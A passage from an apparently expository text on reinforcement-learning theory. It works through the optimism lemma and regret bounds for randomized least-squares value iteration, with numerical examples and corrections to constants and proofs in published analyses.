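**Following the optimal policy through the estimated model.** Now fix the data, and let $\bar V_h$ be the value of the true optimal policy $\pi^*$ in the noisy empirical model, where rewards are $\hat R+w$ and transitions are $\hat P$. Subtracting the Bellman equation for $V^*$ gives, at any state $s$ with $a=\pi^*_h(s)$,

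$$\bar V_h(s)-V^*_h(s) = w_h(s,a) + \varepsilon_k(h,s,a) + \hat P_h\big(\bar V_{h+1}-V^*_{h+1}\big)(s,a).$$

The last term is the same gap one step later, averaged over next states in the estimated model. Substituting repeatedly until the end of the episode gives

$$\bar V_1(s_1)-V^*_1(s_1) = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s} q_h(s)\,\Big[w_h(s,\pi^*_h(s)) + \varepsilon_k(h,s,\pi^*_h(s))\Big],$$

where $q_h(s)$ is the probability that $\pi^*$ is in state $s$ at step $h$ of the estimated model.

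Taking the probabilities from the estimated model matters. We could also write the gap as a sum along the true model's trajectories, but each transition error would then multiply the noisy value $\bar V_{h+1}$ instead of $V^*_{h+1}$, and the confidence set does not bound that product.

**Comparing the bias with the noise.** If the empirical model is in the confidence set, each $\varepsilon_k$ is at least $-b_k$. The errors can therefore lower the sum by at most $B=\sum q_h(s)\,b_k$, where $b_k$ is evaluated at the action $\pi^*$ takes. The noise part is a weighted sum of independent Gaussians, so it is itself Gaussian, with mean zero. Suppose each entry has variance $HS\,b_k^2$. Then the noise part has variance

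$$HS\sum_{h,s}q_h(s)^2\,b_k^2 .$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the square of a sum of $m$ terms is at most $m$ times the sum of their squares. There are $HS$ pairs of state and step, so

$$B^2 = \Big(\sum_{h,s}q_h(s)\,b_k\Big)^2 \le HS\sum_{h,s}q_h(s)^2\,b_k^2 .$$

The bias is therefore at most one standard deviation of the noise. This is the row $\sigma/b=1$ of the table, so $\bar V_1(s_1)\ge V^*_1(s_1)$ with probability at least $\Phi(-1)\approx0.159$.

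**Planning can only raise the estimate.** The agent does not play $\pi^*$, which it does not know. It plays $\pi_k$, the best policy in the noisy model, and $V_{k,1}(s_1)$ is the value of $\pi_k$ there. Since $\pi^*$ is one of the policies the planner could have chosen, $V_{k,1}(s_1)\ge\bar V_1(s_1)$ for every draw of the noise. Hence

$$\mathbb P\big(V_{k,1}(s_1)\ge V^*_1(s_1)\,\big|\,\text{history}\big)\ge\Phi(-1).$$

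The proof has to go through $\pi^*$ because that policy does not depend on the noise. The states that $\pi_k$ visits change with each draw of the noise, so the noise along its path is not Gaussian and does not average to zero. Planning also pushes the estimate upward, as in the earlier two-step example, but the proof ignores this effect.

### How much noise this is

Matching RLSVI's variance $\beta_k/(n+1)$ to $HS\,b_k^2$ gives

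$$\beta_k = SH^3\ln(2HSAk).$$

With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, $\beta$ is about 129,000 at episode 1,000. By then the agent has visited each triple 50 times on average. After 50 visits the noise has a standard deviation of about 50, but no policy can earn more than 10 in an episode. The standard deviation falls below 1 only after about 129,000 visits. The bonus $b_k$ is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{HS}$, here 10, and falls below 1 after about 1,300 visits.

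The variance includes the factor $HS$ because independent noise draws partly cancel, while in the worst case the errors all point downwards and add up. Suppose we leave the factor out and all the $b_k$ equal $b$, so that each noise draw has standard deviation $b$. If $\pi^*$ passes through a single state at each of 10 steps, the errors can total $10b$, but the total noise has a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{10}\,b$. The guaranteed probability of optimism is then $\Phi(-\sqrt{10})$, about 0.0008. If $\pi^*$ spreads evenly over 10 states at every step, averaging over states reduces the standard deviation further, to $b$, and the guaranteed probability falls to $\Phi(-10)$, which is below $10^{-23}$.

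Cauchy–Schwarz holds with equality for the even spread, so with variance $HS\,b^2$ the guaranteed probability of optimism is exactly $\Phi(-1)$. For the path with a single state per step, the same noise is more than enough, and the bound rises to $\Phi(-1/\sqrt{10})$, about 0.38. Xiong and colleagues show that using one shared random number for the whole episode avoids the cancellation. Whether independent draws require a large noise factor is a separate question.

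Even in the even-spread case, 0.159 is only a lower bound on the probability of optimism, because it assumes that every error is negative and as large as the confidence set allows. A quantity between 0 and $H$ has a standard deviation of at most $H/2$, so an average over $n$ visits is typically off by no more than $0.5H/\sqrt n$. At episode 1,000 in the example, $b_k$ is about $3.6H/\sqrt n$, seven times as large. With errors of the typical size, the estimate for $\pi^*$ is optimistic in close to half of episodes, even before planning raises it.

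The logarithm grows with $k$ so that the confidence set can stay valid for an indefinite run. The agent needs to know $S$, $A$ and $H$ to set the noise, but not the number of episodes. If the logarithm were held fixed, the guaranteed probability of optimism would fall slowly. In the example, it would be about 0.11 for an agent that still used the $\beta$ of episode 1,000 at episode 1,000,000.

### Why only the total has to be optimistic

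UCBVI's proof shows by induction that every entry of the value table is optimistic. This argument fails when the noise is independent across steps. With a 0.159 chance of an optimistic draw at each of ten steps, all ten draws are optimistic with probability $0.159^{10}$, or about once in $10^8$ episodes. This probability shrinks exponentially with the horizon.

Bounding regret requires less than this, because the pessimism term contains only the estimate at the starting state. A negative draw at one step does no harm if positive draws at other steps offset it. Russo's argument applies the Gaussian tail bound once, to the total noise, so the probability of optimism does not depend on $H$, although the size of the noise does.

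Zanette, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2019), in *Frequentist Regret Bounds for Randomized Least-Squares Value Iteration*, describe the same difficulty for agents that use features. In a bandit, noise larger than the estimation error is enough to make optimism happen with constant probability. In a Markov decision process, planning carries the noise backwards from step to step, so they also have to keep that probability from falling too fast as the horizon grows. They do this by treating the accumulated noise as a random walk.

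The lemma applies to only one value estimate at a time. It holds for any other state and step taken by itself, since fewer steps remain and the same noise is more than enough. But it does not show that all the estimates are optimistic in the same episode. Some states along the way may have estimates that are too low, so the estimation term still needs a new argument.

### A factor of two in the printed constants

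The $\beta_k$ in Russo's main theorem is $\tfrac12 SH^3\ln(2HSAk)$, half of the value derived above. It gives each entry a variance of $HS\,b_k^2/2$, whereas his optimism lemma assumes $HS\,b_k^2$. The bias can then be as large as $\sqrt2$ standard deviations, and the argument yields

$$\Phi(-\sqrt2)\approx 0.079$$

instead of 0.159. The mean wait for an optimistic draw rises from at most 6.3 episodes to at most 12.7.

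The regret rate doesn't change, because the probability $p$ enters the bound only through the constant factor $1/p$. Two choices give a consistent explicit bound. One keeps the printed $\beta_k$ and replaces $\Phi(-1)$ with $\Phi(-\sqrt2)$ throughout, and the other doubles $\beta_k$ and keeps $\Phi(-1)$. Doubling $\beta_k$ raises the standard deviation of the noise by 41% and halves the expected wait for an optimistic estimate. It is the better choice on the rough measure in the last column of the table, with 6.3 against 9.0.

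Agrawal and colleagues prove the same lemma, following Russo's steps, and state the probability as $\Phi(-\sqrt2)$. Their $\beta_k$ is $H^3S\ln(2HSAk)$, which looks like the doubled value, but their algorithm draws its noise with variance $\beta_k/2$, so the noise is the same as in Russo's theorem. Only the stated probability differs. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, from 2026, still has the mismatch, pairing the halved $\beta_k$ with $\Phi(-1)$.

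### What the guarantee is conditional on

The probability is conditional on the history, which is everything the agent observed before the episode. Given the history, the counts, the empirical model, the errors and the weights $q_h(s)$ are fixed, and only the new noise is random. The bound holds for every history that leaves the model accurate enough, including very unlucky ones. This is much stronger than a 16% chance averaged over histories, which would allow some runs to go wrong early and then have almost no chance of recovery. The bound also limits streaks of pessimistic episodes, even though the episodes depend on one another. While the model stays in the confidence set, the probability of 27 pessimistic episodes in a row is below 1%. With the halved noise, the streak must be 57 episodes long for its probability to be that low.

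The noise must also be independent of the data, so RLSVI draws new noise for each episode. If the agent kept the same draws, a large negative one could keep it away from a state forever, just as an unlucky sample can. Given the history, the noise would no longer be Gaussian with mean zero, so the calculation would not apply. The formula for the variance of the sum requires the noise entries to be independent of each other, so an algorithm with correlated noise needs its own calculation.

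Finally, the empirical model must lie in the confidence set. In episodes where it does not, the proof assumes nothing about optimism and bounds the regret by its largest possible value, $H$. This condition also assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1. If rewards can be larger, both the limit $b_k$ and the noise must grow with their range.

The algorithm of Agrawal and colleagues replaces the estimate for any rarely visited state and action with the largest possible value, $H-h+1$, so in some episodes the policy it plays is not optimal for the noisy model. The planning step of the proof relies on that optimality, so their lemma also requires that no such replacement occurs in the episode.

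## Turning occasional optimism into a regret bound

The optimism lemma guarantees an optimistic estimate in about one episode in six. In the others, the agent's estimate may be too low, so the proof cannot drop the pessimism term. Russo's proof bounds this term by comparing it with the spread of the agent's own random estimates.

Let $V^*$ be the optimal value at the starting state, $V^\pi$ the true value of a policy $\pi$ there, and $V_k(\pi)$ the value of $\pi$ there in the noisy model of episode $k$. The agent plays the policy $\pi_k$ that maximises $V_k(\pi)$, and its estimate is $V_k=V_k(\pi_k)$. Let $\mathbb P_k$ and $\mathbb E_k$ be probabilities and averages given everything the agent observed before episode $k$, so only the new noise is random. By the optimism lemma, $\mathbb P_k(V_k\ge V^*)\ge p$ with $p=\Phi(-1)$ whenever the empirical model is accurate enough.

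### Why one optimistic episode in six is not enough

There is a tempting shortcut. In an optimistic episode the regret is at most the estimation term, which shrinks as data arrive. One episode in six is optimistic, so the total regret should be about six times what an always-optimistic agent would suffer. In symbols, the shortcut claims that

$$\mathbb E_k\big[V^*-V^{\pi_k}\big]\;\le\;\frac1p\,\mathbb E_k\big[(V^*-V^{\pi_k})\,\mathbf 1\{V_k\ge V^*\}\big],$$

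where $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This would be true if pessimistic episodes were on average no worse than optimistic ones, and there is no reason to expect that.

Suppose a one-step problem has two actions. The agent knows that one is worth 0.9. The other is worth 1, but the agent estimates it at 0.8 from data and adds noise with standard deviation 0.2. It therefore values the uncertain action at $0.8+0.2Z$, with $Z$ standard normal, and plays it whenever this value exceeds 0.9. Its overall estimate, $V_k=\max(0.9,\;0.8+0.2Z)$, is optimistic when $Z\ge1$, which has probability 0.159. The agent plays the better action in every optimistic episode, so its regret in those episodes is zero. But it plays the known action in 69% of all episodes and loses 0.1 each time, so its average regret is 0.069. Multiplying the regret in optimistic episodes by $1/0.159$,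 or about 6, therefore doesn't bound the average regret.

The gap can be much worse than this. Suppose an agent runs UCBVI with probability 0.16 in each episode, and otherwise sets its value estimates to zero for every action except a poor one, which it plays. Given any history, its estimate is optimistic about 16% of the time. Its regret still grows linearly with the number of episodes, because it plays the poor action in 84% of them regardless of the data it has gathered.

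RLSVI avoids this because it draws its high and low estimates from the same distribution, whose width depends on the visit counts. If the estimates are often far below $V^*$ but sometimes reach it, the distribution must be wide. A wide distribution means the agent has little data on the policies that the high draws favour. It plays those policies when such draws occur, and the new data narrows the distribution.

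### The conditioning inequality

Suppose some number $V_{\text{low}}$, fixed by the history, lies below every value that $V_k$ could plausibly take. Suppose also that $V_k$ is optimistic with probability at least $p$ given the history. Then

$$V^*-V_{\text{low}}\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb E_k\big[V_k-V_{\text{low}}\big]}{p}.$$

The proof is short. If $V^*$ is below $V_{\text{low}}$, the left side is negative and the right side is not. Otherwise, $V_k-V_{\text{low}}$ is never negative, so throwing away the pessimistic draws can only lower its average. On the draws that remain, $V_k$ is at least $V^*$. Hence

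$$\mathbb E_k[V_k-V_{\text{low}}]\;\ge\;\mathbb E_k\big[(V_k-V_{\text{low}})\mathbf 1\{V_k\ge V^*\}\big]\;\ge\;(V^*-V_{\text{low}})\,\mathbb P_k(V_k\ge V^*)\;\ge\;p\,(V^*-V_{\text{low}}).$$

Dividing by $p$ completes the bound on $V^*-V_{\text{low}}$. Every plausible draw satisfies $V_k\ge V_{\text{low}}$, so its pessimism term $V^*-V_k$ is at most $V^*-V_{\text{low}}$, and the same bound applies to it.

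The left side contains the optimal value, which depends on a policy the agent may never play. The right side contains only the agent's own estimates. Zanette and colleagues use the inequality in this form and then split the right side by adding and subtracting the true value of the policy played:

$$V_k-V_{\text{low}}=\big(V_k-V^{\pi_k}\big)+\big(V^{\pi_k}-V_{\text{low}}\big).$$

The first bracket is the estimation term. For the second, they define $V_{\text{low}}$ as the smallest starting value that the algorithm could compute from any noise within its high-probability limits. This value comes from planning too, so at each state it is the maximum of the low estimates over actions and is at least the low estimate for the action $\pi_k$ takes. With $a=\pi_{k,h}(s)$, this gives

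$$V^{\pi_k}_h(s)-V_{\text{low},h}(s)\;\le\;Q^{\pi_k}_h(s,a)-Q_{\text{low},h}(s,a).$$

The right side equals the noise and model error at $(s,a)$ plus the same gap at the next step, averaged over the true transitions. Repeating this to the end of the episode leaves a sum of errors along the path that $\pi_k$ actually follows. Because the agent follows this path, the visit counts along it rise and the errors shrink. The optimal policy was needed only to prove that $V_k$ reaches $V^*$ often enough.

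Gaussian noise has no lowest possible value, so $V_{\text{low}}$ is a valid lower bound only while the noise stays within certain limits. If it leaves them with probability $\delta$, then a draw is both optimistic and within limits with probability at least $p-\delta$, so the argument needs $\delta<p$. Zanette and colleagues therefore state their theorem for failure probabilities below $\Phi(-1)$. The inequality also averages over the noise, whereas regret accrues in the episodes that actually happen. Zanette and colleagues handle this by replacing $\mathbb E_k[V_k]$ with the realised $V_k$ plus a mean-zero fluctuation. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which limits sums of such fluctuations even when they depend on the past, bounds their total by order $H\sqrt K$ up to logarithms, so the regret bound holds with high probability. Russo bounds expected regret and does not need this step.

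### Russo's version, without a lower bound

Russo uses the mean of the agent's estimate where Zanette and colleagues use $V_{\text{low}}$. This avoids the limits on the noise, but it requires a different way to connect the spread to the policy played. He starts from the usual split, averaged over the noise:

$$\mathbb E_k\big[V^*-V^{\pi_k}\big]=\big(V^*-\mathbb E_k[V_k]\big)+\mathbb E_k\big[V_k-V^{\pi_k}\big].$$

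The last term is already about the policy played, so the work is in the first.

**Markov's inequality.** Write $x^+$ for the larger of $x$ and 0, and let $c=1/\Phi(-1)$, which is just below 6.31. The claim is that

$$V^*-\mathbb E_k[V_k]\;\le\;c\;\mathbb E_k\Big[\big(V_k-\mathbb E_k[V_k]\big)^+\Big].$$

If the estimate is optimistic on average, the left side is at most zero and the bound holds. Otherwise, let $g=V^*-\mathbb E_k[V_k]>0$ be the amount by which the average estimate is too low, and let $X=\max(V_k-\mathbb E_k[V_k],0)$ be the amount by which the estimate overshoots its average. Markov's inequality gives $\mathbb E_k[X]\ge g\,\Pr_k(X\ge g)$. Since $X\ge g$ exactly when $V_k\ge V^*$, which happens with probability at least $1/c$, the expected overshoot is at least $g/c$.

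**The chosen policy is greedy.** The mean $\mathbb E_k[V_k]$ averages over draws in which the agent would choose different policies. To compare $V_k$ with something that concerns only $\pi_k$, define $\mu(\pi)=\mathbb E_k[V_k(\pi)]$ for each fixed policy $\pi$. This is the estimate of $\pi$ averaged over the noise. The best policy in each draw does at least as well as any policy fixed in advance, so for every $\pi$

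$$\mu(\pi)=\mathbb E_k[V_k(\pi)]\;\le\;\mathbb E_k\Big[\max_{\pi'}V_k(\pi')\Big]=\mathbb E_k[V_k].$$

This holds for every policy, so it also holds for whichever one the agent picks, and $\mu(\pi_k)\le\mathbb E_k[V_k]$ for every draw. Replacing the mean by the smaller number $\mu(\pi_k)$ can only increase the overshoot:

$$\mathbb E_k\Big[\big(V_k-\mathbb E_k[V_k]\big)^+\Big]\;\le\;\mathbb E_k\Big[\big|V_k-\mu(\pi_k)\big|\Big].$$

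Russo now supposes a second, independent draw of the noise for the same episode. Let $\tilde V_k(\pi)$ be the value of $\pi$ in the model with that noise, which the algorithm never computes. The second draw has no influence on the choice of $\pi_k$, so the average of $\tilde V_k(\pi_k)$, given the first draw, is exactly $\mu(\pi_k)$. But the agent chose $\pi_k$ because its value was high under the first draw, so $V_k(\pi_k)$ is biased upwards. In the example, when the agent plays the uncertain action, its estimate for that action averages 1.03, while $\mu$ for the same action is 0.8.

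The absolute value of an average is at most the average of the absolute values, so the second draw can take the place of $\mu(\pi_k)$. Inserting the true value $V^{\pi_k}$ between the two draws then gives

$$\mathbb E_k\big|V_k-\mu(\pi_k)\big|\;\le\;\mathbb E_k\big|V_k-\tilde V_k(\pi_k)\big|\;\le\;\mathbb E_k\big|V_k-V^{\pi_k}\big|+\mathbb E_k\big|\tilde V_k(\pi_k)-V^{\pi_k}\big|.$$

**The result.** Both terms on the right now measure how badly a model predicts the value of the policy the agent is about to play. The pessimism term contributes $c$ copies of each, and the estimation term one more copy of the first. When the empirical model is outside the confidence set, the regret of the episode is at most $H$. Summing over episodes gives Russo's Lemma 6:

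$$\text{Regret}(K)\;\le\;(c+1)\,\mathbb E\sum_{k=1}^K\big|V_k-V^{\pi_k}\big|\;+\;c\,\mathbb E\sum_{k=1}^K\big|\tilde V_k(\pi_k)-V^{\pi_k}\big|\;+\;H\sum_{k=1}^K\mathbb P(\text{model outside the set}),$$

where Regret is the expected regret. The last sum is the expected number of failures of the confidence set, which grows at most logarithmically in $K$ by the count in the previous section. The other two sums are prediction errors, and bounding them takes only concentration arguments. With the halved noise of Russo's theorem, $c$ is about 12.7 instead.

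The second draw is convenient but unnecessary for RLSVI. The noise is added to the rewards and has mean zero, so $\mu(\pi)$ is the value of $\pi$ in the empirical model without noise. Therefore $V_k-\mu(\pi_k)$ is the total noise that $\pi_k$ accumulates in that model, and the steps above show that the average pessimism is at most $c$ times the expected size of this total. Replacing $\tilde V_k(\pi_k)$ in the lemma with the noise-free estimate avoids the second draw and gives a slightly smaller bound.

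The greedy step assumes that the agent plans exactly, but many practical planners do not. If the agent's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the noisy model, the same steps still work, with at most $(c+1)\varepsilon$ extra regret per episode. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* treats the planner as a black box of this kind and requires accuracy $1/\sqrt T$ in each of $T$ rounds, so the planning errors add up to order $\sqrt T$.

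### The two-action example in numbers

The average of $V_k=\max(0.9,\;0.8+0.2Z)$ is 0.940, so the mean pessimism is 0.060. The expected amount by which $V_k$ exceeds its average, counting shortfalls as zero, is 0.0287. Multiplying this by 6.30 gives the bound from Markov's inequality, 0.18, which is three times the mean pessimism. The agent can always choose the known action, so every draw is at least 0.9. Setting $V_{\text{low}}=0.9$ in the form with a lower bound gives a slightly larger bound, $0.0396/0.159=0.25$, for a true gap of 0.1.

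The remaining steps are looser still. Replacing the mean by $\mu(\pi_k)$ raises 0.18 to 0.44. The right side of Lemma 6, including the estimation term, is 0.63, compared with a true regret of 0.069. Using the noise-free estimate in place of the second draw would lower the right side to 0.57.

None of these numbers is useful for a single decision, since the agent can never lose more than 0.1, but the bound becomes useful as the noise shrinks. In every column of the table, the true values are 0.9 and 1, and the estimate for the uncertain action is one standard deviation below its true value. Each column corresponds to about 16 times as much data on that action as the previous one.

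| | Noise 0.2 | Noise 0.05 | Noise 0.0125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of playing the uncertain action | 0.31 | 0.84 | nearly 1 |
| Mean pessimism | 0.060 | 0.046 | 0.0125 |
| Markov bound on the mean pessimism | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.031 |
| Full bound of Lemma 6 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| True regret | 0.069 | 0.016 | below $10^{-12}$ |

The probability of an optimistic draw is 0.159 in all three columns, so the improvement comes entirely from the shrinking noise. The full bound barely changes between the first two columns because the agent plays the uncertain action much more often in the second, and Lemma 6 includes prediction errors only for the action played. In the third column the regret is almost zero, although the estimate is still too low 84% of the time. Once the noise is small compared with the 0.1 gap between the actions, a slightly low estimate no longer changes what the agent does,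 but the bound still includes a term for the pessimism.

### What a pessimistic episode costs

With noise of 0.2, the estimate is pessimistic when $Z$ is below 1. If $Z$ is between 0.5 and 1, which happens in 15% of episodes, the agent still plays the uncertain action, so it loses nothing and gains an observation. If $Z$ is below 0.5, the agent plays the known action, loses 0.1 and learns nothing about the uncertain one.

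In this last kind of episode, randomised exploration incurs extra regret because its estimates are not guaranteed to be optimistic. The agent learns nothing new about the uncertain action, so its next estimate is a fresh draw from the same distribution. On average it plays the known action 2.2 times between one try of the uncertain action and the next, for a total regret of about 0.22. An always-optimistic agent would have avoided this regret, because its bonus would have sent it to the uncertain action straight away. But the loss in each such episode is limited by how far apart the agent's plausible estimates are, and every try of the uncertain action brings them closer together. Zanette and colleagues similarly explain that a pessimistic agent still chooses a reasonable policy from shrinking confidence intervals, so its mistakes become less severe, and that it makes exploration progress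 about once every $1/p$ episodes.

The factor $1/p$ is the best possible for the conditioning inequality. If $V_k$ equals $V^*$ with probability $p$ and $V_{\text{low}}$ otherwise, the average of $V_k-V_{\text{low}}$ is $p(V^*-V_{\text{low}})$, and the inequality holds with equality. Any improvement has to use more information about the distribution than the probability of optimism and the average spread.

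Hamidi and Bayati (2020), in *Toward Better Use of Data in Linear Bandits*, use the squared spread. Their baseline, which plays the role of $V_{\text{low}}$, is the highest of the lower confidence limits on the available actions. They ask that the squared distance from this baseline to the optimal value be at most $1/p$ times the average squared distance from the baseline to the agent's estimate, and call this optimism in expectation. An always-optimistic algorithm satisfies the condition with $p=1$. So does posterior sampling when one averages over the prior. With $W$ an upper limit on the expected total of the squared confidence widths of the actions played, and $D$ a constant that accounts for rare failures, their regret bound over $T$ rounds is

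$$2\sqrt{\Big(\frac{2W}{p}+D\Big)T}.$$

The probability now enters the bound as $1/\sqrt p$ instead of $1/p$. A rough count suggests that this is the natural rate. If the agent tries an uncertain action in a fraction $p$ of $T$ rounds, it collects $pT$ observations, so its remaining uncertainty is of order $1/\sqrt{pT}$. Losing that much in most rounds adds up to $T/\sqrt{pT}=\sqrt{T/p}$. At $p=0.159$, the change reduces the factor from 6.3 to 2.5. When the noise is a third as large as the estimation error, $p$ is 0.00135 and the factor falls from 741 to 27.

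A loose lower bound on $p$ can also make the constant in the regret bound larger than necessary. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses the standard lower bound $1/(4\sqrt{e\pi})\approx0.086$ for the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 1, but the actual probability is about 0.159. Dividing by this lower bound gives a multiplier of 11.7, while dividing by the actual probability would give 6.3.

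### When the probability is not constant

The argument works for any $p > 0$, but the bound grows with $1/p$, so the first thing to check in a new algorithm is what $p$ depends on.

If a proof requires a separate optimistic draw at every step, $p$ shrinks exponentially with $H$. At $H=10$ the multiplier $1/p$ is about $10^8$, so the resulting bound is worse than the trivial bound $T$ unless $T$ is enormous.

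A dependence on the number of states is less harmful. *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning* (2017), by Shipra Agrawal and Randy Jia, describes a sampling rule for actions with few observations. The rule subtracts a confidence width from each estimated transition probability and gives all the removed probability to one next state chosen uniformly at random. The sampled model is optimistic if that state is the most valuable one, which has probability $1/S$, and the estimates are accurate, which has probability at least one half. So $p$ is about $1/(2S)$, and a single draw per episode would multiply the regret bound by $2S$. Their algorithm instead draws many samples to form one optimistic model. Russo noted in 2019 that the paper's analysis contained a significant error and that no correction was yet online.

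In linear problems, the probability of optimism $p$ can fall with the number of features $d$. Hamidi and Bayati consider an agent that samples its parameter from the usual posterior with the standard deviation multiplied by $\iota$. They obtain $p=\tfrac14\Phi(-\rho/\iota)$, where the confidence radius $\rho$ grows like $\sqrt d$. With twenty features and no inflation ($\iota=1$), $\Phi(-\sqrt{20})\approx4\times10^{-6}$ if we ignore the logarithms in $\rho$. Even with the square root, the multiplier $1/\sqrt p$ is then about 1,000. Setting $\iota=\rho$ makes $p$ a constant again but adds much more noise. This calculation shows that the proof breaks down without inflation, but not that the algorithm does, and some newer proofs avoid the optimism event altogether.

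*Variance-sensitive Thompson sampling for generalised linear bandits, revisited* treats $p$ as a design choice.

That 2026 paper concerns one-step problems in which the average reward is a known curve, such as the logistic function, applied to a linear score. The designer picks any $p$ below one half and finds the number $z_p$ that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $p$. If the noise multiplier is at least $\sqrt e/z_p$, then after a warm-up phase every draw is optimistic with probability at least $p$ given the history, as long as the confidence set is valid. The required multiplier is 1.65 for $p=0.159$ and 3.3 for $p=0.31$. It includes the factor $\sqrt e$ because the variance of the reward depends on the unknown parameter, and the agent can overestimate that variance by a factor of up to $e$.

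Finally, $p$ can decline over time. If it falls like $k^{-\alpha}$ in episode $k$ while the prediction errors shrink like $1/\sqrt k$, the bound sums terms of order $k^{\alpha-1/2}$ and grows like $K^{1/2+\alpha}$. At $\alpha=\tfrac12$ it is linear in $K$ and no longer guarantees that the agent learns. A slow decline does little harm. In the earlier example, where the agent's noise always uses the logarithm of 1,000 instead of the current episode number, $\alpha$ is about 0.04, so the bound grows like $K^{0.54}$. Noise that shrinks like $1/n$ while the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ does far more harm, because $p$ then falls exponentially in the number of visits $n$.

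### Where such proofs go wrong

Mistakes in this argument are easy to miss. Russo's acknowledgements thank two readers, Mark Sellke and Chao Qin, who separately found the same mistake in his original proof of Lemma 6. He then revised the lemma, but the acknowledgements do not describe the error. In the revised proof, Russo warns that $\mu(\pi_k)$ generally differs from the average of $V_k(\pi_k)$ given $\pi_k$, because the same noise determines both the policy and its estimated value. A proof would wrongly equate the two if it treated the chosen policy as fixed in advance and averaged the noise along its path to zero. In the two-action example, this would give an average estimate of 0.8 for the uncertain action in the episodes where the agent plays it, but the actual average is 1.03.

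Even if each path of states is optimistic with constant probability, the average over paths need not be. Take ten equally likely paths, each with a total error of $m$ and independent noise of standard deviation $m$. Each path is optimistic with probability 0.159. The average still has error $m$, but its noise has standard deviation only $m/\sqrt{10}$, so it is optimistic with probability $\Phi(-\sqrt{10})$, about 0.0008. The proof of the optimism lemma in the copy of Russo's paper dated 20 August 2019 overlooks this. It uses a noise variance of $H\,b_k^2$ per entry, without the factor $S$ in the $HS\,b_k^2$ derived earlier. It shows that the total noise along any single path covers the total error with probability at least $\Phi(-1)$, then wrongly applies the same bound to the average over paths. The noise in the main theorem of the same copy does include the factor $S$, and with it the lemma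 holds up to the factor of two discussed earlier.

The proof should also end with a sum of widths along the path of the agent's own policy $\pi_k$, as both versions above do. One can bound the pessimism term directly by a sum of noise and error widths along the path of the optimal policy. That bound is correct but useless, because the agent may never visit those states, in which case the counts there never grow and the widths never shrink.

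## Controlling the remaining error in the tabular case

The conversion to prediction errors leaves one gap per episode, between the value the noisy model assigns to the agent's policy and the policy's true value. How fast this gap shrinks as data arrive determines the final regret rate.

### Three errors along the agent's path

Russo breaks the gap into contributions from single steps. If $w_h$ is the noise that the agent added at step $h$, then

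$$V_{k,1}(s_1)-V^{\pi_k}_1(s_1)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big(w_h+(\hat R_h-R_h)+(\hat P_h-P_h)V_{k,h+1}\Big)\Big].$$

The average is over the states that $\pi_k$ visits in the true environment, with each term evaluated at the action $\pi_k$ takes there. The optimism lemma used the reverse of this identity, which averages over paths in the estimated model and contains the true $V^*$. Here the paths must come from the true environment because only real visits increase the counts.

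Each of the three errors is at most some factor times $1/\sqrt{n+1}$ after $n$ visits. The pigeonhole principle then bounds the sum, as in the UCBVI proof. With $T$ visits to $HSA$ combinations of step, state and action,

$$\sum_{k,h}\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_k+1}}\;\le\;2\sqrt{HSAT}.$$

We still have to find the factor for each error. Hoeffding's inequality gives only a logarithmic factor for the reward error, so the reward errors add up to order $\sqrt{HSAT}$.

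The noise has standard deviation of order $H^{3/2}\sqrt{S}/\sqrt{n+1}$, which gives a total of order $H^2S\sqrt{AT}$ over the run. The agent prefers actions with lucky draws, so the noise on its path is larger than typical noise. Russo allows for the worst case by multiplying every standard deviation by the largest standard normal draw of the whole run, in absolute value, which adds only a logarithmic factor. With 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and a million episodes, the agent makes 200 million draws, and the largest is about 6 in absolute value, compared with 0.8 for a typical draw.

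The transition error contributes the most to the bound, because $V_{k,h+1}$ and $\hat P_h$ come from much the same data and Hoeffding's inequality again fails. Russo bounds this error by the total absolute error in the transition probabilities times the largest absolute value of $V_{k,h+1}$. The total absolute error is of order $\sqrt{S/n}$. It equals the largest value of $\sum_{s'}u(s')(\hat P-P)(s')$ over all $2^S$ ways of setting each $u(s')$ to $+1$ or $-1$. Covering all of these at once puts a factor of $2^S$ inside the logarithm in Hoeffding's inequality, and since $\ln 2^S=S\ln 2$, this adds a term proportional to $S$ under the square root.

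The largest value is also big. A draw for an untried action has standard deviation of order $H^{3/2}\sqrt S$, and a policy can collect one such draw at each of $H$ steps, so the noisy values can reach order $H^{5/2}\sqrt S$. Altogether the transition errors add up to

$$\sqrt S\cdot H^{5/2}\sqrt S\cdot\sqrt{HSAT}=H^3S^{3/2}\sqrt{AT}.$$

### Where Russo's bound loses its extra factors

Russo's theorem states a regret of order $H^{5/2}S^{3/2}\sqrt{AT}$, a factor of $\sqrt H$ smaller than this, but his lemmas give the larger figure. One bounds the values by $H^3\sqrt{SK}$ and another bounds the squared transition errors by $S^2AH$. Multiplying the first by the square root of the second gives $H^{7/2}S^{3/2}\sqrt{AK}$, which is $H^3S^{3/2}\sqrt{AT}$ since $K=T/H$. In a separate slip, the pigeonhole sum for the noise and reward terms is printed as $\sqrt{HSAK}$. It should be $H\sqrt{SAK}$, because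 each of the $H$ steps has $SA$ counters that share $K$ visits and so contributes $\sqrt{SAK}$. Neither slip changes the main claim, that regret grows like $\sqrt T$ with polynomial factors in $S$, $A$ and $H$. Later papers quote the theorem's rate.

UCBVI with a Hoeffding bonus has regret of order $H^{3/2}\sqrt{SAT}$, so the sum above is larger by a factor of $H^{3/2}S$. One $\sqrt S$ comes from bounding the total absolute error in the transitions, which Azar and colleagues avoided for optimistic algorithms. The other $H^{3/2}\sqrt S$ comes from estimated values that range over $H^{5/2}\sqrt S$, although no true value exceeds $H$. Russo identifies both factors of $\sqrt S$ and attributes the second to the size of the injected noise. He conjectures that a more careful analysis could remove both, citing numerical experiments and an informal Bayesian argument.

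### Values outside the possible range

An exploration bonus can also be large, but an optimistic algorithm caps its estimates at $H$ and remains optimistic, because the true value never exceeds $H$. Plain RLSVI doesn't cap its estimates. At episode 1,000 of the running example, the noise on an untried action has a standard deviation of about 360, although no policy's return can exceed 10.

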